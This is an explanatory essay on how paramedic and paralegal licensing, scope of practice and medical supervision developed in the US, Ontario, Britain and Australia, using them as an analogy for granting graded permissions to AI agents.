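# Paramedic and paralegal licensing as a precedent for graded autonomy in AI agents

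## What a licence, a scope of practice and supervision are

Occupational licensing is the system by which governments restrict certain kinds of work to individuals who have met set requirements. Medicine and law are both licensed, and both have neighbouring occupations whose members do part of the doctors' or lawyers' work. Paramedics give drugs and carry out procedures that were once reserved for doctors. They first worked under doctors' direction, but in some countries they now practise on their own judgement. In the Canadian province of Ontario, paralegals represent clients without a lawyer's supervision, but only in a limited range of legal matters.

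Companies that build and use AI agents face a similar decision about which actions an agent may take alone and when to allow it more. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools to reach a goal, such as sending an email, changing a file or placing an order. The question is how far the methods that law and medicine used to widen the work of paralegals and paramedics would also work for AI agents.

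### What a licence does

A licence gives a person legal permission to do work that the law forbids to anyone unlicensed. In 1889, in *Dent v. West Virginia*, the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to require a licence to practise medicine.

A certificate is weaker than a licence. Under the Vermont Statutes (2020), for instance, practising a licensed occupation without a licence is unlawful, whereas certification is voluntary. A person without a certificate may do the same work but may not use the word "certified". The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) adds registration, under which people must list their name, address and services with the government before they start work but need not prove any training.

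An occupation is licensed if the law reserves the work for people the state has authorised, even if its everyday name includes "certified" or "registered". A "certified nurse aide" must hold the certificate before working in a nursing facility, so the National Governors Association counts the occupation as licensed. Registered nurses also hold a licence, according to a Minnesota Legislature document.

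An employer such as a hospital or an ambulance service can narrow what a licence holder does on its premises, but it cannot permit what the law forbids. Dismissal ends one job, while losing a licence ends the right to practise anywhere in the state. This is why the National Association of State EMS Officials' *National EMS Scope of Practice Model 2019* (2021), a US template for state rules on emergency medical services (EMS), rejects the common belief that paramedics work "under the physician's license". If they did, the state could respond to a dangerous paramedic only by acting against the doctor. The paramedic would carry on, while the doctor, who might have been able to correct the problem, would be at risk. American paramedics therefore hold their own licences, even though a doctor oversees them.

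Governments license only some of the work that could go wrong. Nebraska's code, which the National Governors Association quotes, reserves licensing for work that could do serious harm, has a clearly definable scope, lies outside what ordinary people do for themselves, and is done by practitioners who "are highly independent and cannot be closely supervised". Under the last condition, a licence is partly a substitute for a supervisor. Paramedics have both a licence and a supervisor, which makes some sense because the supervising doctor is usually miles away.

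### Scope of practice and delegation

A scope of practice is the set of acts a practitioner may lawfully perform, and the conditions and settings in which they may perform them. The standard of care is a separate requirement to treat each patient as a reasonable practitioner would in the circumstances. According to the National Association of State EMS Officials, acting outside the scope is a criminal offence, while falling below the standard of care may lead to a civil claim.

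Setting a scope takes more than clinical evidence. The panel that revised the US template in 2018 found that research could show whether a treatment worked but generally not which level of worker should give it. For example, the panel split evenly on whether emergency medical technicians (EMTs), who rank below paramedics, should place a type of breathing tube called a supraglottic airway. It accepted that EMTs could learn the skill but left it out of their scope because it thought the skill belonged with experienced practitioners rather than new entrants. Some states allow EMTs to do it under strict medical oversight.

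Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* restricts a list of "controlled acts" and provides separately for delegation and for exceptions. There are fourteen controlled acts, according to the CRTO, which regulates the province's respiratory therapists. Each health profession has its own statute listing the ones its members may perform. A respiratory therapist may perform any other controlled act only by delegation or under a legal exception.

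Delegation means a licensed professional authorises someone else to perform an act that the law reserves to that professional. The Ontario Medical Association advises doctors that they must delegate when an act falls outside the other person's scope. The authority then comes from the doctor. A midwife needs no delegation to deliver a baby, because that act is within a midwife's own scope.

### The four gates

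Under the national template, an American ambulance worker must meet four requirements for each skill, and a different party controls each requirement. A licence alone therefore does not entitle the worker to perform every act within its scope.

- **Education** means that the person has trained in the skill. Schools control it, subject to state approval and, for paramedics, national accreditation.
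- **Certification** means that an outside examiner has verified the person's competence. The main examiner is a private body, the National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians. In 2017, 45 states and the District of Columbia required its certificate for a first paramedic licence.
- **Licensure** is the state's grant of legal authority.
- **Credentialing** is a local decision that a particular licensed person may perform a particular act there. In EMS it belongs to the medical director, the doctor who oversees an ambulance service's care.

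The four gates are easiest to tell apart when someone has passed some but not others. An EMT halfway through paramedic school has learned skills that she is not yet allowed to use. A former military medic may have both training and certification in stitching wounds, but stitching is not a core skill in civilian ambulance work, so he needs special authorisation from the state and the medical director. An off-duty paramedic who comes across an accident outside her own area has usually passed three gates but not the fourth. If she performs an advanced procedure there, the National Association of State EMS Officials treats it as a breach of her scope.

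A licence sometimes permits more than initial training covers. Some states allow paramedics to sedate and paralyse a patient to insert a breathing tube, although initial courses usually do not teach this and the certifying examination does not cover it. The local service then has to teach the procedure and test paramedics' competence itself.

New treatments often start outside ambulance workers' permitted scope, with a medical director who wants them added. This is how emergency medical responders, the most basic level of ambulance worker, came to give naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Most states let a medical director apply for a wider scope by showing a need and a way to keep patients safe. In states without such a procedure, the director cannot get the scope widened this way.

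### Forms of supervision

Forms of supervision differ mainly in when the supervisor exercises judgement. In the tightest form, the supervisor is beside the practitioner during the work. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), the rules for American doctors in specialist training, requires first-year residents to start this way, with a senior doctor present for the key parts of the patient encounter.

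Approval by phone is one step less strict. The practitioner is alone with the patient, describes the case and asks for permission, and the supervisor decides whether to give it for that patient. This is prior review, meaning that someone checks the decision before it takes effect.

A standing order is a written instruction that lets a paramedic treat a defined condition without calling a doctor. The doctor has already decided how to treat everyone who meets certain criteria, and the paramedic decides whether this patient meets them. Ontario doctors use a similar instrument, the medical directive, which the Ontario Medical Association says covers any patient who fits the written criteria and need not name patients. These instruments give the practitioner a good deal of discretion, since misjudging the criteria means giving the wrong treatment, and no doctor is on the phone to catch the mistake.

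Under retrospective review, the supervisor checks decisions afterwards. The review comes too late to help the patient concerned, but it can change the next decision or lead the supervisor to withdraw a credential. It often accompanies standing orders. Medical directors in the United States sometimes supervise in the field or by radio, but more commonly they write protocols and review the quality of care.

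In autonomous practice, the loosest arrangement, practitioners have no supervisor. They work on their own licence and judgement, without a doctor's or lawyer's authorisation. The licensing body, which has the legal power to grant, limit and withdraw licences, can still act against them, and so can the courts.

The same label can mean different things in different official documents. "Direct supervision" of a resident means that a senior doctor is present or watching live. For diagnostic tests under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, it means only that a doctor is immediately available to help, according to AHRA's *Supervision Requirements in 2026*. The Center for Connected Health Policy's *Final 2026 Physician Fee Schedule* (2025) reports that Medicare now permanently accepts live video, but not an audio call, as immediate availability for most of the services concerned.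 Ambulance crews, by contrast, can get approval by radio to give a dose of a controlled drug.

A person's place on this range can change with experience and from case to case. The ACGME expects supervision of a resident to loosen with experience, even for the same procedure, and requires the programme director to assess each resident against specific criteria. It also allows supervision to tighten again when a case is unusually complex or urgent.

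### One drug, four gates

Suppose a paramedic wants to inject morphine into a patient with a crushed leg, and no doctor is present. She learned the doses and dangers of such drugs in an accredited course and passed the certifying examination. Her state licence covers injected pain relief, which the national template allows paramedics and advanced EMTs to give, but not ordinary EMTs. The medical director of her ambulance service has credentialed her to give it.

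Morphine is a controlled drug, so federal law also applies. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Registering Emergency Medical Services Agencies Under the Protecting Patient Access to Emergency* (2026), a rule in force since 9 March 2026, covers only staff who hold both a state licence or certification and a medical director's credential. It therefore writes these last two gates into federal law, but not the first two. One member of the public told the agency that overmedication in the field had killed patients, and objected that the rule required no extra training. The agency replied that Congress had given it no authority to set medical training requirements.

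A paramedic who has passed the gates is eligible to give morphine, but the rule also requires a standing order or a verbal order before she gives it to a particular patient. A standing order sets the medical criteria in advance. A verbal order is given to her directly, for instance by radio or telephone, when she makes a request about a specific patient. Neither allows her to write a prescription.

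Afterwards her service must record the dose, the patient, who gave the drug, which doctor's order she relied on and whether that order was standing or verbal. It must keep the record for at least two years. Members of the National Association of EMS Physicians wanted the rule also to require a quality programme and a yearly audit for the medical director to review. The Drug Enforcement Administration agreed that medical directors are responsible for monitoring how their staff use these drugs, but declined to prescribe a method. Federal law therefore requires the records needed for a later review but lets others decide how to conduct it.

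### Three lines of autonomy, and AI agents

Autonomy in these occupations varies by which acts a person may perform, under what supervision, and in which setting. The national template's list of drugs clearly shows the variation in acts, and one entry shows the variation in setting.

| Drug | Emergency medical responder | EMT | Advanced EMT | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasal spray to reverse an opioid overdose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
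| Aspirin for suspected heart pain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccines | No | Only in a public health emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Injected pain relief | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | No | No | No | Yes |

The vaccine entry dates from March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Federal officials added injection into muscle to EMTs' everyday work but allowed them to vaccinate only during a public health emergency. The same template says a scope of practice "does not vary based on circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with an entry that applies only in an emergency.

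Licensing, scope of practice and supervision can vary independently. An American paramedic performs a wide range of acts under a doctor's oversight, while an Ontario paralegal handles a narrow range of matters without oversight. It is not obvious which of the two has more autonomy, and ranking them on a single scale would obscure part of the difference. Anyone who assigns AI agents autonomy levels, based on how much each agent does without human approval, faces the same difficulty.

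Two kinds of organisation decide what an AI agent may do. The developer builds the underlying AI model, and the deployer puts it to work, as a bank might in customer service. One company can be both. They control the agent mainly through permissions, which are settings that determine which actions it may take and which need a person's approval. Permissions can vary in the same three ways. A deployer might let an agent read customer records but not delete them. It might require a person to approve each refund, or it might write a rule that allows refunds below a certain sum in advance, much as a paramedic's standing order allows certain treatments, and have staff check the log each week. It might also allow an action on a test copy of a database but not on the live one.

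A permission most resembles credentialing among the four gates, since it is a local decision about a particular agent and a particular act. Unlike a licence, it lifts a restriction that the company itself imposed and does not change what the law forbids. A company that trains an agent, tests it and sets its permissions controls three decisions that American ambulance services divide among a school, an examiner and a medical director.

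## How doctors supervise paramedics

Under medical direction, a doctor authorises and oversees the care that paramedics give. The doctor in charge, the medical director, controls the last of the four gates and continues to supervise paramedics who have passed it. Most of this supervision happens before or after treatment. The exception is a phone or radio call in which a doctor makes a decision about a patient during treatment.

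### The medical director's job

In the United States, a medical director usually writes an ambulance service's standing orders, including the drugs and doses for each condition. The director then credentials each paramedic to use them. During treatment, the director or another doctor takes calls about cases that the orders do not cover. Afterwards, the director reviews the records and can send a paramedic for retraining or withdraw the credential.

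O'Meara, Wingrove and Nolan (2017) reviewed the research on this system in *Clinical leadership in paramedic services*. They write that even a licensed American paramedic cannot work without a medical director, who takes responsibility for whether the care is appropriate. They also quote a handbook for medical directors, which argues that the director should have the final word on all patient care and be able to restrict a paramedic's work immediately.

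### Ontario's base hospitals

Ontario paramedics depend on doctors even more. Unlike nurses, midwives and respiratory therapists in the province, they do not belong to a self-regulating profession, so a doctor has to delegate to them the legal authority to perform controlled acts. The County of Renfrew, which has its own paramedic service, points out this difference and wants it changed.

Doctors in Ontario supervise paramedics through base hospitals, which the health minister designates. Under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 257/00*, a base hospital programme delegates controlled acts, gives medical advice, reports on the quality of care and provides the continuing education that paramedics need to keep their delegation. The province oversees the programmes, and each host hospital signs a performance agreement with the ministry, according to the Ontario Ministry of Health's *Emergency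 health services*.

American medical directors often write their own protocols, but Ontario has one set of medical directives for the whole province, in the Ministry of Health's *Advanced Life Support Patient Care Standards* (2025). The local medical director decides which paramedics may use them. Ontario calls this approval "certification", although it is closer to American credentialing than to an outside examiner's certificate.

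Paramedics work at one of three levels (primary care, advanced care or critical care), and a regulation lists the controlled acts for each. A medical director may also authorise a paramedic, without promoting her, to perform acts from the list one level up. Some directives are "core" and others are "auxiliary", or optional. A base hospital introduces auxiliary directives only if the ambulance service agrees.

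Paramedics have to keep earning their certification. RPPEO (2026), the base hospital programme for eastern Ontario, lists the main requirements:

- They must not go more than 90 days in a row without caring for a patient.
- They must treat at least ten patients a year at their level, or gain other experience that the medical director accepts.
- They must pass through at least one evaluation a year, which may test knowledge, skills or a simulated case.
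- Primary care paramedics need eight hours of continuing education a year, and advanced care paramedics need 24.

The first two requirements show only that a paramedic has had recent practice. To judge how well she treats patients, the medical director can audit her records, send someone to watch her work, or review her calls to the base hospital doctor. If she falls short or there is a safety concern, the director may deactivate her certification, which removes her authority to perform controlled acts. She regains that authority only after her employer asks for reactivation, the base hospital reviews her care, and she shows that she is competent.

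### How the directives change

Version 5.4 of the directives took effect on 2 June 2025. *Medical Directive Pocketbooks*, a page for paramedics from another base hospital programme, CEPCP, lists that version and a guide to it updated in September 2026. The Ontario Ministry of Health has posted the next version, 5.5, of its *Advanced Life Support Patient Care Standards* (2025) without an effective date. Version 5.5 adds auxiliary directives that let primary care paramedics give opioid pain relief and treat combative patients and seizures.

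The list of past versions gives some idea of how Ontario widens paramedics' work. In May 2018 the ministry added directives on pain relief and on reinserting an emergency breathing tube in the neck. Both were auxiliary at first, so services could choose whether to adopt them, but sixteen months later the ministry made them core. The ministry can also widen a directive by changing a single condition. In July 2017 it lowered the minimum patient age for naloxone from 18 to 12. It made a change in the other direction in July 2023, when it moved its directives on chemical exposure to the auxiliary sections.

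### One emergency call

Suppose a man with diabetes becomes confused at home in Ontario, and his wife calls 911. A primary care paramedic wants to measure his blood sugar. The man holds out his hand, which may count as consent if he is capable of consenting. The paramedic may normally presume that a patient is capable, but this man's confusion is a reason to doubt it, so she has to assess his capacity. If he is incapable, his wife may be able to decide for him. Separate rules on consent apply if he is in immediate danger. The paramedic makes all these judgements without a doctor.

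When a paramedic finds that a man's blood sugar is low, she consults the directive for low blood sugar. Like every directive, it has five parts. The indications describe the problem it covers, the conditions are facts that must be present before she treats him, and the contraindications are facts that rule the treatment out. The treatment section gives the procedure or dose, and the last part offers clinical guidance. If the man meets the criteria and the directive doesn't require her to call a doctor, she treats him on her own judgement.

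In Ontario, whether a primary care paramedic may give a patient sugar through a vein depends on an earlier decision by her medical director. With "autonomous IV" authorisation, she may insert the line herself and give treatment through it. Some of her colleagues have an older authorisation, "assist IV", which Ontario no longer grants. They may insert a line only when an advanced care paramedic asks them to and directly supervises them, and they may not give anything through it.

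If his blood sugar is normal but he is still confused, the directive no longer applies. She can look for another that fits, or contact the base hospital doctor, which Ontario paramedics call "patching". She has to patch if she wants to perform a controlled act that no directive delegates to her, because only a doctor can give her the authority. The doctor cannot examine the patient, so he has to rely on her description.

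If the man recovers, he may prefer to stay at home. The paramedic may discharge him only if her base hospital has authorised her to and the directive allows it. She must first explain the likely diagnosis and the signs that should make him call again, and check that he has food, access to follow-up care and a responsible adult to watch him. Afterwards she writes a report of the call, in which she must explain any departure from the directives.

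### Whether supervision improves care

O'Meara and colleagues concluded that little research either supported or refuted the effectiveness of medical direction. They searched two medical databases and Google Scholar, mainly for papers published since 2000, and found 26 relevant papers. Nineteen were about medical direction, and seven were about clinical governance, a system more common in Britain and Australia that spreads responsibility for safety across the organisation. Many of the papers on medical direction were guidelines or commentaries that assumed its value.

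Two American studies in the review did report better results. Munk and colleagues (2009) found that medical direction was associated with better scores on measures of care. Cushman and colleagues (2010) looked back at a programme in which paramedics sedated and paralysed patients to insert a breathing tube. Close oversight by doctors, both during and after treatment, was associated with better cognitive skills among the paramedics, but the researchers could not show that the oversight caused the improvement. Paramedics' cognitive skills are also only an indirect measure of whether patients did better.

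According to the review's summaries, none of the 26 papers compared standing orders with calls for permission, so the review doesn't show whether a doctor's approval prevents enough errors to justify the extra time at the scene. To answer that, a study would have to measure both the errors and the time.

Weak evidence that supervision helps does not show that it has no benefit, because a poor study can miss a real effect. Suppose paramedics make a serious drug error on one call in 1,000, and supervision cuts this to one in 2,000. In a study of 2,000 calls with supervision and 2,000 without, researchers would expect one error with supervision and two without. Chance could easily produce that difference. Researchers would need roughly 47,000 calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

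American researchers have no obvious comparison group for studying the effect of medical direction, because paramedics in the United States cannot work without a medical director. They can compare services with more and less active directors, but the services with active directors may also have more money or better training. They can also compare the United States with countries that have ended medical direction, but those countries differ in education and health care too. O'Meara and colleagues found no study comparing the results of North American services with those of mature services that have no medical direction.

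The review leans toward self-regulation, and one of its writers, Michael Nolan, worked for the County of Renfrew's paramedic service. But it also reports that the evidence for clinical governance is thin, which makes its criticism of medical direction more credible. Its findings cast doubt on the assumption that having a medical director makes a service safe. In Western Australia, for instance, a government inquiry found serious failures of clinical governance in an ambulance service that had one. The review's findings do not, however, justify removing doctors' supervision.

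### Where supervision breaks down

If a paramedic can't reach a doctor, she has to wait or act without advice. Even a successful call takes time, which matters more for a patient who has stopped breathing than for one with a broken wrist. A standing order lets her start treatment without calling, which avoids the delay but means she doesn't get a second opinion.

A service can meet the requirement to have a medical director even if its paramedics rarely deal with one. In a survey by Studnek and colleagues (2009), which the review includes, a third of American ambulance workers had limited contact with their medical director. Slifkin and colleagues (2009) found that rural services had trouble recruiting directors at all.

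In a South Korean study by Kim and colleagues (2015), ambulance workers most often asked for medical direction to get help evaluating the patient. This help is awkward to give by phone because the doctor cannot examine the patient and depends on what the caller has noticed. These calls probably work best when the paramedic can describe the case well but is unsure what to do.

RPPEO monitors paramedics mainly through the reports they write after each call, and acknowledges that a medical director cannot assess care that nobody documented. In March 2026 it was reviewing its monitoring to bring it closer to the provincial standard. It had let some paramedics complete an online learning module in place of the ten-patient requirement for the 2025–26 certification year, and was still examining the evidence for such substitutes.

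Rules can also differ between medical directors. The County of Renfrew complains that delegation by base hospitals leads to regional variation and makes it hard for paramedics to move. London Health Sciences Centre, which hosts a base hospital programme, says certification is portable across all eight of Ontario's regions. Both may be partly right, because a paramedic can take her certification with her, but her new region may not have adopted the same auxiliary directives. She may then have to stop giving a treatment she gave safely the week before.

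### The death of Elijah McClain

On 24 August 2019 police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Elijah McClain, a 23-year-old Black massage therapist, after a caller reported that he looked suspicious. An officer put him in a neck hold and he briefly lost consciousness. Two fire department paramedics, Jeremy Cooper and his supervisor Peter Cichuniec, arrived a few minutes later. The officers told them McClain was "definitely on something" and had shown extraordinary strength.

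According to Judge Jones (2026), in *People v. Cichuniec*, the paramedics decided that McClain had "excited delirium", a supposed condition of extreme agitation, and agreed to inject him with ketamine, a fast-acting anaesthetic. Their dosing rule was 5 milligrams per kilogram. McClain weighed about 65 kilograms (143 pounds), so the rule called for 325 milligrams. Cichuniec guessed 85 kilograms, which would have meant 425 milligrams, and Cooper guessed 100. They gave him 500 milligrams, over 50% more than the rule allowed for his real weight. McClain stopped breathing, and doctors declared him brain dead a few days later.

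The paramedics worked from a protocol and their training, and the court's account mentions no call to a doctor before the injection. The case shows some limits of written instructions. The protocol gave a formula that looked safe, but the paramedics had to supply the weight and the diagnosis, and they got the weight badly wrong. Cichuniec also cited McClain's agitation to justify part of the dose, although witnesses disagreed about whether the protocol allowed this. An AI agent acting under a pre-approved rule can fail in the same way if it misreads the facts the rule depends on.

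The paramedics were also trained to do checks that might have exposed the mistake. Neither spoke to McClain or took his pulse before the injection, and neither monitored him until he was in the ambulance. A doctor on the phone might have asked about his pulse and prompted them to check it. The doctor would probably not have caught the wrong weight, because the paramedics would have supplied the estimate.

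Some of the fault may lie in what the paramedics had learned. The American Medical Association and other bodies have since rejected excited delirium as a diagnosis. The diagnosis had also reached Ontario, where the Ministry of Health's *Paramedic practice documents* include an archived 2012 training bulletin on it. A standing order can spread a medical mistake to every paramedic who follows it, and an audit of whether they followed it will not reveal the mistake.

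### Who answered for the harm

The local district attorney declined to prosecute anyone. In 2020 Colorado's governor ordered the state attorney general to investigate, and a grand jury later indicted the two paramedics and three police officers, but no doctor. In December 2023 a jury convicted both paramedics of criminally negligent homicide. It also convicted Cichuniec of assault for his part in giving a drug without consent or a lawful medical purpose. Reuters' *Colorado court orders retrial for paramedics in Elijah McClain case* (2026) reports that jurors convicted one of the officers of criminally negligent homicide and acquitted the other two.

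Cooper received 14 months in a work-release programme and four years' probation. Cichuniec received five years in prison (PBS, *Homicide convictions reversed for paramedics who injected Elijah McClain with ketamine*), but the trial judge reduced this to four years' probation in 2024. The judge noted that Cichuniec had to decide quickly as the senior paramedic at the scene (Associated Press, *Homicide convictions reversed for Colorado paramedics who injected Ketamine into Elijah McClain*).

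On 4 June 2026 the Colorado Court of Appeals overturned both homicide convictions and ordered new trials on that charge. The trial judge had told jurors to compare the defendants with a "reasonable person". When they asked what standard of care this meant, he told them to give the words their ordinary meanings. Judge Jones (2026), in *People v. Cooper*, held that jurors should have compared the defendants with a reasonable paramedic treating someone in McClain's condition in Aurora in 2019. A person without medical training would probably have done nothing, so jurors might have thought that any injection was grossly negligent.

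The court upheld Cichuniec's assault conviction, even though the jury had acquitted Cooper, who gave the injection, of the same charge. Jones reasoned that jurors could have found that Cooper committed the act but accepted a legal defence for people who reasonably treat a patient in an emergency under a doctor's direction. The attorney general said he would appeal to the state supreme court, and the appeal could delay any new trials, according to Peipert, Brown and Gruver (2026), in *What to know about new trials ordered for two paramedics*.

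Under the appeals court's ruling, a paramedic's training and protocols help determine whether a jury may call his care criminally negligent. Following them can support his defence, as both men's lawyers argued, and departing from them can help convict him. If the protocol itself is wrong, a paramedic who follows it carefully may still have acted reasonably by the standards of the time, and the doctor who approved it may never have known about the patient. The McClain rulings do not decide whether that doctor would be liable.

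## How paramedics came to practise without a supervising doctor

Paramedics in Britain and Australia treat patients under their own registration, and the law does not require a doctor to authorise each paramedic. Over about fifty years, hospital doctors, ministers, parliaments and licensing bodies each gave them a different part of this authority, and employers still hold some of it.

Registration is more demanding in these countries than in the American scheme described earlier, which only requires people to list their details with the government. A British or Australian paramedic must complete an approved course, and the licensing body can remove anyone who proves unfit from the register. But registration mainly protects the title. Other people may do much of the same work, such as dressing a wound or advising someone to stay at home, as long as they don't call themselves paramedics. Prescription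 medicines are the main exception, because the law controls who may supply and give them, so much of the history of paramedics' autonomy concerns medicines law.

| Date | Change | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | A Brighton doctor trains ambulance crews to treat heart patients | None specific to paramedics |
| 1985 | The UK pilots a national training scheme | Department of Health decision |
| 2000 | UK registration begins | Professions Supplementary to Medicine Act 1960 |
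| April 2018 | Experienced UK paramedics can train to prescribe | Human Medicines (Amendment) Regulations 2018 |
| 2018 | The UK licensing body decides to approve only degree-level courses | Its own standards for courses |
| 1 December 2018 | Australian national registration begins | Health Practitioner Regulation National Law |
| 2025 | Victoria creates paramedic practitioners, who can prescribe | Drugs, Poisons and Controlled Substances Amendment (Paramedic Practitioners) Act 2025 |

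### Britain, from hospital schemes to a national register

In 1971 the cardiologist Douglas Chamberlain began training ambulance crews in Brighton to treat patients with heart problems. Doctors elsewhere soon set up their own schemes, according to *The history of the UK Paramedic* on the training website Ambulance CPD. No statute created the new role, and crews learned whatever skills the local doctor chose to teach them.

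In 1979 a medical commission on accidents argued that ambulance crews should learn advanced resuscitation because they usually reached the patient first. The government commissioned a University of York study, which in 1984 estimated that each round-the-clock ambulance with a specially trained crew would save four or five lives a year. Some doctors disputed the figure, but the Department of Health began a national pilot in 1985, and every ambulance service in the country eventually adopted the scheme. Regional ambulance schools taught a standard course with help from local hospitals.

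*Paramedics and professionalism* (2013) dates state registration to 2000, although Ambulance CPD dates it to 1999. The Health Professions Order 2001 soon replaced the original licensing body with the Health Professions Council, now the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC). From then on, a paramedic answered to a national body as well as to an employer. Doctors still sit on ambulance services' boards and influence how paramedics work, but a paramedic's right to practise no longer depends on a doctor.

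When Britain recognised paramedics as a profession in 2000, they did not need a degree to register. Universities and ambulance services had started joint degree courses in the early 1990s, but the HCPC did not decide to stop approving courses below degree level until 2018.

### Prescribing and general practice

British paramedics at first gave medicines by following rigid protocols, according to *Knowledge, attitudes and practices of UK paramedics regarding pharmacology*. They later relied on legal exemptions, now in schedules 17 and 19 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which list medicines they may give without a prescription. Many more medicines are now available under patient group directions, which work much like standing orders and which each regional NHS ambulance trust can adapt to its needs. Paramedics who change employers keep the exemptions, which are part of national law,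 but not the patient group directions, which belong to the organisation that issued them.

Since April 2018, paramedics in advanced roles have been able to train as independent prescribers, who choose and prescribe medicines on their own judgement. They take a course that includes supervised practice with a doctor, and the HCPC then adds a note to their entry in the register. The note works like a second licence for a small and experienced group.

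When Stenner, van Even and Collen (2021) interviewed some of the first paramedics to qualify as independent prescribers for *Paramedic independent prescribing*, the law did not let paramedics prescribe controlled drugs such as morphine, even though they were used to giving these drugs in ambulances. The government planned to let them prescribe a limited range.

Paramedics needed no new licence to work in the practices of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors whom British patients normally see first. A practice can hire a paramedic, and an NHS scheme helps to pay for the post. The number of paramedics in English general practice tripled in about five years, according to *Paramedic or GP consultations in primary care* (Hollingworth, Gadah-Jeynes and colleagues, 2025).

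### Registration in Australia

Ruth Townsend applied to join the New South Wales ambulance service in 1996 and within three days had an offer to start training the following Monday. Some of her fellow recruits had been working as plumbers, builders and secretaries the week before. They spent 12 weeks learning "policies, procedures and protocols", mostly by rote, from a curriculum that the service's medical director had largely written. Townsend already had a three-year nursing degree.

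Townsend later became a lawyer, and her *The Role of Law in the Professionalisation of Paramedicine in Australia* (2017) describes a ten-year campaign by paramedics to win professional status. They wanted to join the national scheme that already covered doctors and nurses, and New South Wales opposed them for a time. Registration began on 1 December 2018 under the Health Practitioner Regulation National Law, which Queensland first enacted in 2009.

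### The drugs still belonged to the employer

Registration gave Australian paramedics a protected title and a licensing body, but not the authority to obtain drugs for their work. Under the drug laws, an ambulance service usually holds that authority, and its paramedics use it as employees. A registered paramedic hired by a trekking company to look after its customers may be able to treat a walker with a broken leg, but her registration does not entitle her to collect ketamine from a pharmacy for her kit.

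In 2020, the Australian lawyer Michael Eburn answered a reader of his blog, Australian Emergency Law, who had asked what paramedics would need to become fully autonomous. The reader suggested the power to prescribe, refer patients to specialists, bill Medicare (Australia's public health insurance) and obtain their own drugs. Eburn thought the power to obtain drugs was the essential one. The others would help paramedics run a business or widen their work, but without their own drugs they "need their employer's permission" to practise their profession at all.

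Whether paramedics are autonomous depends partly on what counts as autonomy. Few people would say that a hospital doctor lacks autonomy because she relies on her employer for equipment and staff, and she can still write prescriptions if she leaves. By contrast, a paramedic who left an Australian ambulance service in 2020 kept her registration but generally lost access to the drugs she needed to use much of her training. A reader who had worked in South Africa said that independent paramedics there could get drugs from a pharmacy themselves and recorded them in a personal register.

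Legal responsibility also stayed largely with employers. Eburn noted that people who allege negligence by an Australian paramedic normally sue the employer. One paramedic replied that he found the idea of defending his own decisions in court intimidating, but thought it would also give him grounds to refuse an employer's instructions. His point applies to delegation in general, since it is hard to hold someone fully responsible for a decision that another person can overrule.

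In its submission on the 2026 summer fires in Victoria, the Australasian College of Paramedicine (ACP) complained that "outdated and inconsistent regulation" had limited what registered paramedics could do, and asked the state to change its drug regulations. The college represents paramedics and has an interest in widening their powers, but its complaint suggests that registration had not solved the drug-law problem Eburn described.

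### Victoria's paramedic practitioners

Victoria has dealt with part of the problem by creating a new grade, the paramedic practitioner. Its parliament passed the *Drugs, Poisons and Controlled Substances Amendment (Paramedic Practitioners) Act 2025* on 6 February 2025. Australian Emergency Law's *Victorian legislation to recognise paramedic practitioners* (2024) explains the bill, which was to take effect by 12 November 2025. A paramedic practitioner is a registered paramedic with a prescribed postgraduate qualification and any experience the regulations require. Practitioners may obtain, possess, use, sell or supply medicines in four legal classes, including controlled drugs, if the health minister has approved the medicine.

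The government said that the new practitioners would assess, diagnose and treat patients without taking them to hospital. Eburn pointed out that paramedics needed no new law to do this, and the Act changed only their authority over medicines.

The bill did not require practitioners to work for Ambulance Victoria, the state's ambulance service, so in principle they could work for a clinic or for themselves. But the master's degree at Monash University was for Ambulance Victoria paramedics with more than five years' experience, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Australia’s First Paramedic Practitioner Laws Pass Parliament* (2025). The state had put $20 million into the role, 30 paramedics were in the first class, and the government planned to send graduates to regional areas in 2026. An employer that controls who gets the training can therefore control who gets a new kind of authority,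 even when the law gives that authority to the individual. By February 2026 the state had introduced its first practitioners, according to The Indian Sun's *Victoria expands MICA paramedic training to boost frontline emergency care* (2026).

### How far shortage explains the change

Politicians and researchers often say a shortage of doctors explains the growth of paramedics' work. *A realist evaluation to explain and understand the role of paramedics* (Eaton, Wong and colleagues, 2025) attributes their move into British general practice to an "unsustainable workload" and a workforce crisis. In the Victorian debate, the opposition's Georgie Crozier described a health system in crisis, with workforce problems throughout (Parliament of Victoria, *Thursday, 6 February 2025*, 2025). Supporters of Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals make a similar argument.

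The growth of non-emergency calls may matter even more, because it changes what a paramedic needs to be able to do. Emergency calls for ambulances in England rose from about one million a year in the mid-1960s to 10.7 million in 2015–16, including some passed on from another NHS phone line. One evaluation estimated that only 0.6% of calls involved an immediate threat to life, and that about 10% were emergencies. Some researchers attribute the growth in demand to an ageing population. Others attribute it to the decline of home visits by GPs at night and at weekends, in which case the shortage of doctors partly caused the growth in calls.

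Standing orders work well for a heart attack, where the paramedic gives a dose and takes the patient to hospital, but badly for a chest infection, which needs a course of medicine. New Zealand is changing its law for this reason. Its paramedics can give certain medicines under standing orders but cannot prescribe them, so a patient may get a first dose at home and still have to see a doctor for the rest. LiveNews.co.nz's *Paramedics to be able to prescribe medicines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government said it would make suitably qualified paramedics "designated prescribers" under the Medicines Act 1981. The health minister stressed the benefit to rural patients, some of whom have no other health professional nearby.

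A shortage of doctors explains the earlier steps less well. When Chamberlain began training crews in 1971, British GPs still visited patients at home at all hours. But people with heart attacks often died before a doctor could treat them, and a few more GPs would not have fixed that. A shortage also doesn't explain why Australian paramedics needed registration, since their employers could already expand their duties.

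*Perspectives from the frontline of two North American community paramedicine programs* (Martin and O'Meara, 2019) describes rural services in Ontario and Colorado that had begun sending paramedics on home visits. Managers there faced the same pressures as those in Britain and Australia, including too few health workers and a growing number of non-emergency calls. But doctors ordered the home visits in Colorado, and Ontario's paramedics still did not regulate their own profession. Both places widened what paramedics did but left doctors in charge, so a shortage of health workers alone does not lead to autonomous practice.

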